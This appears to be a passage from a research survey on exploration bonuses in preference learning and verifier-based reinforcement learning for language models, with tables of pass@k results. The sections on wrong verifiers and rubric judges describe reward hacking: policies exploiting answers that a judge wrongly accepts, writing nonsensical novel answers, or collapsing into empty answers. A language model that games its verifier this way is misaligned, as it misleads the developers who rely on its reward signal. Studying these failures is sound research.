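In online preference learning, people keep comparing new answers as training proceeds. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) describes an optimistic objective for this setting that is nearly a mirror image of PET's. Leaving out the reference policy, the two objectives for the reward model are:

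pessimistic: minimise β · prediction loss + value of the best policy

optimistic: minimise prediction loss − α · value of the best policy.

The prediction loss measures how poorly the reward model fits the human choices so far. Among reward models that fit about equally well, the first objective selects one under which the policy can gain little, and the second selects one under which it can gain a lot. The second, optimistic objective overrates answers whose reward is uncertain, so the language model writes more of them.

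The bonus is useful because someone then compares the answers it leads the policy to produce. In each round, the algorithm in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) draws one answer from the current policy and one from the previous policy, observes which is preferred, and refits the reward model before adding a new bonus. PET works from a fixed set of comparisons, so no new comparison would correct an overrated answer.

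Measuring uncertainty directly in a large language model takes a lot of computation. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) therefore derives a condition under which a bonus steers the model towards uncertain answers without an explicit uncertainty estimate.

### Bonuses for answers that a verifier can check

Training on correct answers often makes a language model's answers less varied. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while a high pass@32 means the model can still find a solution by trying different approaches.

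Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found that as a model settles on answers to the questions it can solve, it also tries fewer different answers to those it can't. They gave the model a count-based bonus of 1/√N for each final answer, where N is how often it has given that answer to that question. Counting works here, unlike with camera images, because the model gave fewer than 50 distinct answers per question on average, even over many samples.

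The plain bonus helped the models solve more training questions but didn't reliably improve test results. Song and colleagues point out that with an exact verifier, one visit is enough to learn whether an answer is correct. If the answer 42 is wrong, it will always be wrong, yet the bonus is still 0.71 when the count reaches two and 0.5 when it reaches four. They suspect that repeat visits to wrong answers harmed the models' performance on new questions.

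They tried two changes. The first subtracts a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, the adjusted bonus is positive for an answer's first three appearances and negative after its fourth. The second penalises answers that repeat within the current batch. The table gives test results at the end of training, averaged over three runs. Llama trained on an easier set of problems than Qwen did.

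| Training | Llama, pass@1 | Llama, pass@32 | Qwen, pass@1 | Qwen, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 21.5% | 39.5% | 39.9% | 58.0% |
| Count-based bonus | 23.3% | 42.5% | 39.2% | 58.0% |
| Bonus minus a constant | 22.8% | 41.7% | 41.9% | 58.9% |
| Penalty for repeats | 23.8% | 42.6% | 41.2% | 59.4% |

The gains are modest, and some are no larger than the variation between runs. Accuracy and variety can also move in opposite directions. When Llama trained on the harder problems, subtracting a constant raised its best pass@1 from 21.8% to 24.3% but lowered its best pass@32 from 47.4% to 44.8%.

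Subtracting a constant would eventually penalize the model for a correct answer it gives often, a problem familiar from VICE. Song and colleagues avoid this by switching the bonus off whenever every answer in the batch is correct, which they can do because the verifier identifies the correct answers.

Other results are mixed. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) reports higher pass@k than all its baselines after rewarding variety across whole solutions. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) gave a document-searching agent a bonus for retrieving sets of documents that no other attempt in the batch had found. The resulting agent solved four problems that the untrained agent had failed, but failed three that the untrained agent had solved. Training without the bonus did better. The paper suggests that the bonus could add little because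 the agent's searches were already varied.

### A separate explorer for language models

In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) train one model to explore and another to do the task, much as OOO does for robots. The explorer trains with a random-network bonus, and a filter keeps its shortest correct, complete solution to each problem. The student starts from the same original model as the explorer, learns to imitate these solutions, and then trains on correctness alone. In the full method, the student becomes the starting point for another round.

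The table gives average pass@1 and pass@64 on five sets of mathematics problems. All the trained models received the same number of reinforcement learning updates.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Ministral-3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.4% / 73.8% | 61.1% / 79.9% | 28.0% / 56.5% |
| Correctness only | 45.6% / 74.6% | 62.6% / 81.1% | 29.6% / 60.1% |
| Correctness and novelty bonus | 45.1% / 74.4% | 62.2% / 80.8% | 29.2% / 59.2% |
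| Explorer and student, one round | 48.9% / 77.8% | 64.7% / 84.5% | 32.2% / 64.6% |
| Explorer and student, full method | 51.8% / 83.0% | 66.5% / 87.6% | 34.8% / 72.6% |

Adding the bonus directly lowered accuracy by about half a point. After training, the model also did worse than before on tests of general knowledge and instruction following, which the mathematics reward doesn't measure. A robot arm that learns a single task has fewer other abilities for training to damage. With separate models, accuracy and pass@64 both rose, even though the explorer got worse.

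The filter and the student's later training were both necessary. On one set of problems, the student scored 52.8% when it imitated filtered solutions and then trained on correctness. It scored 49.8% if the solutions were unfiltered, 49.8% if it skipped the later training, and 50.1% if it trained on correctness alone.

The explorer's bonus applies only to answers that the verifier accepts. Punjwani and Goldblum found that giving it for every answer made training unstable, because the model could increase its reward by writing original but nonsensical answers. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) uses the same restriction. The restriction avoids the choice between optimism and pessimism, since the bonus rewards variety among known successes rather than uncertain answers. However, it doesn't directly help with problems the model has never solved, because an original wrong answer gets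 no more reward than a familiar one.

### When the verifier is wrong

Even verifiers for mathematics make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors. In one comparison, a rule-based verifier rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. These errors reduce the difference in average reward between correct and wrong answers to a fraction J of what a perfect verifier would give, about 0.90 for the rule-based verifier and 0.50 for the judge.

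The survey's main conclusion is that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. The table shows some of the results the survey reports.

| Verifier error | Effect on training | Accuracy, with and without the error |
|---|---|---|
| Reverses the reward on 40% of questions at random (J = 0.2) | Delay or a slightly worse result | 72.0% and 75.9% |
| Reverses it on 50% of questions (J = 0) | No learning | not given |
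| Accepts wrong answers with a certain opening | Plateau | 64.3% and 85.6% |
| Accepts wrong answers with a certain word | Collapse | 0.6% and 85.6% |

Random errors can do harm even when J is positive. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of questions had reversed rewards, although J was 0.4. In another study, which used a fixed training length and a drift penalty, random errors lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. At the same J, missed successes generally did less harm than false successes, as in robotics.

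A systematic error leads to reward exploitation only if the policy can produce answers that trigger it. In the controlled experiments, the damage depended on how often the model already produced the wrongly accepted answers and how much extra reward they received. Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 for 60% of its answers and 0 for the rest. If the verifier always accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, that kind earns more than the average of 0.6, and training makes it more common. At a 40% acceptance rate, it earns less than average and becomes rarer. An arm that succeeds in 1% of attempts has much less protection, because a false success accepted 10% of the time still earns ten times the arm's average reward.

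Errors in a judge or verifier do less damage when the policy can't find them. In one study, faulty program tests raised the training reward by about eight points but barely changed accuracy on other tests. By contrast, five of ten training runs with one judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers, because the judge's errors were easy to find.

An exploration bonus could make the model more likely to encounter such errors, because it rewards unusual answers. The explorer and student might be especially vulnerable if a judge replaced the exact verifier. The filter keeps the shortest accepted solution, so it would keep an empty answer that the judge had wrongly approved.

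Correcting the judge can help. In one study, retraining a judge on its known false successes prevented all eight collapses seen with the original judge, but a new search still found errors. Occasional use of a trusted verifier alongside a faulty one was less effective. With the trusted verifier used on every tenth training step, learning was delayed instead of reaching a plateau. Preventing collapse required using it on every second step, and the model still produced answers that the faulty verifier wrongly accepted. This method did not correct the faulty verifier, whereas in VICE-RAQ successes confirmed by a person also helped retrain the detector.

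Good results don't prove that a verifier is accurate, either. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its score on a standard mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Models from other families gained little or got worse, and the improvement mostly disappeared on newer problems. Gupta and Joshi describe the cause as disputed, and one possible explanation is that the model's original training data contained test problems. They recommend random rewards as a control, much like the wrong rewards that exposed the survival instinct in robot recordings.

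### Tasks without an exact answer

In medicine or creative writing, developers often use a judge with a rubric, which lists the criteria for a good answer. Gupta and Joshi report that as a policy trained with a weak medical judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the judge had credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65%. This rise didn't occur with a stronger judge. But judges without the rubric still preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts, so the rubric had missed something that a more accurate judge couldn't supply.

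*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) offers an optional novelty bonus for tasks of this kind. It compares the language model's internal representations of several answers to the same prompt and gives a larger bonus to an answer whose representation the others don't cover. Unlike the explorer's bonus, it applies to every answer, so it can reward either an original success or an original way of misleading the judge. These two cases are States B and C, and there is no exact verifier to tell them apart.

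A few true outcomes can still help if a developer chooses them carefully. In a study covered by *Checking the Checkers*, a model that otherwise generated its own rewards received correct labels for 20% of its problems. Training avoided collapse when the method selected those problems, but not with random selection.
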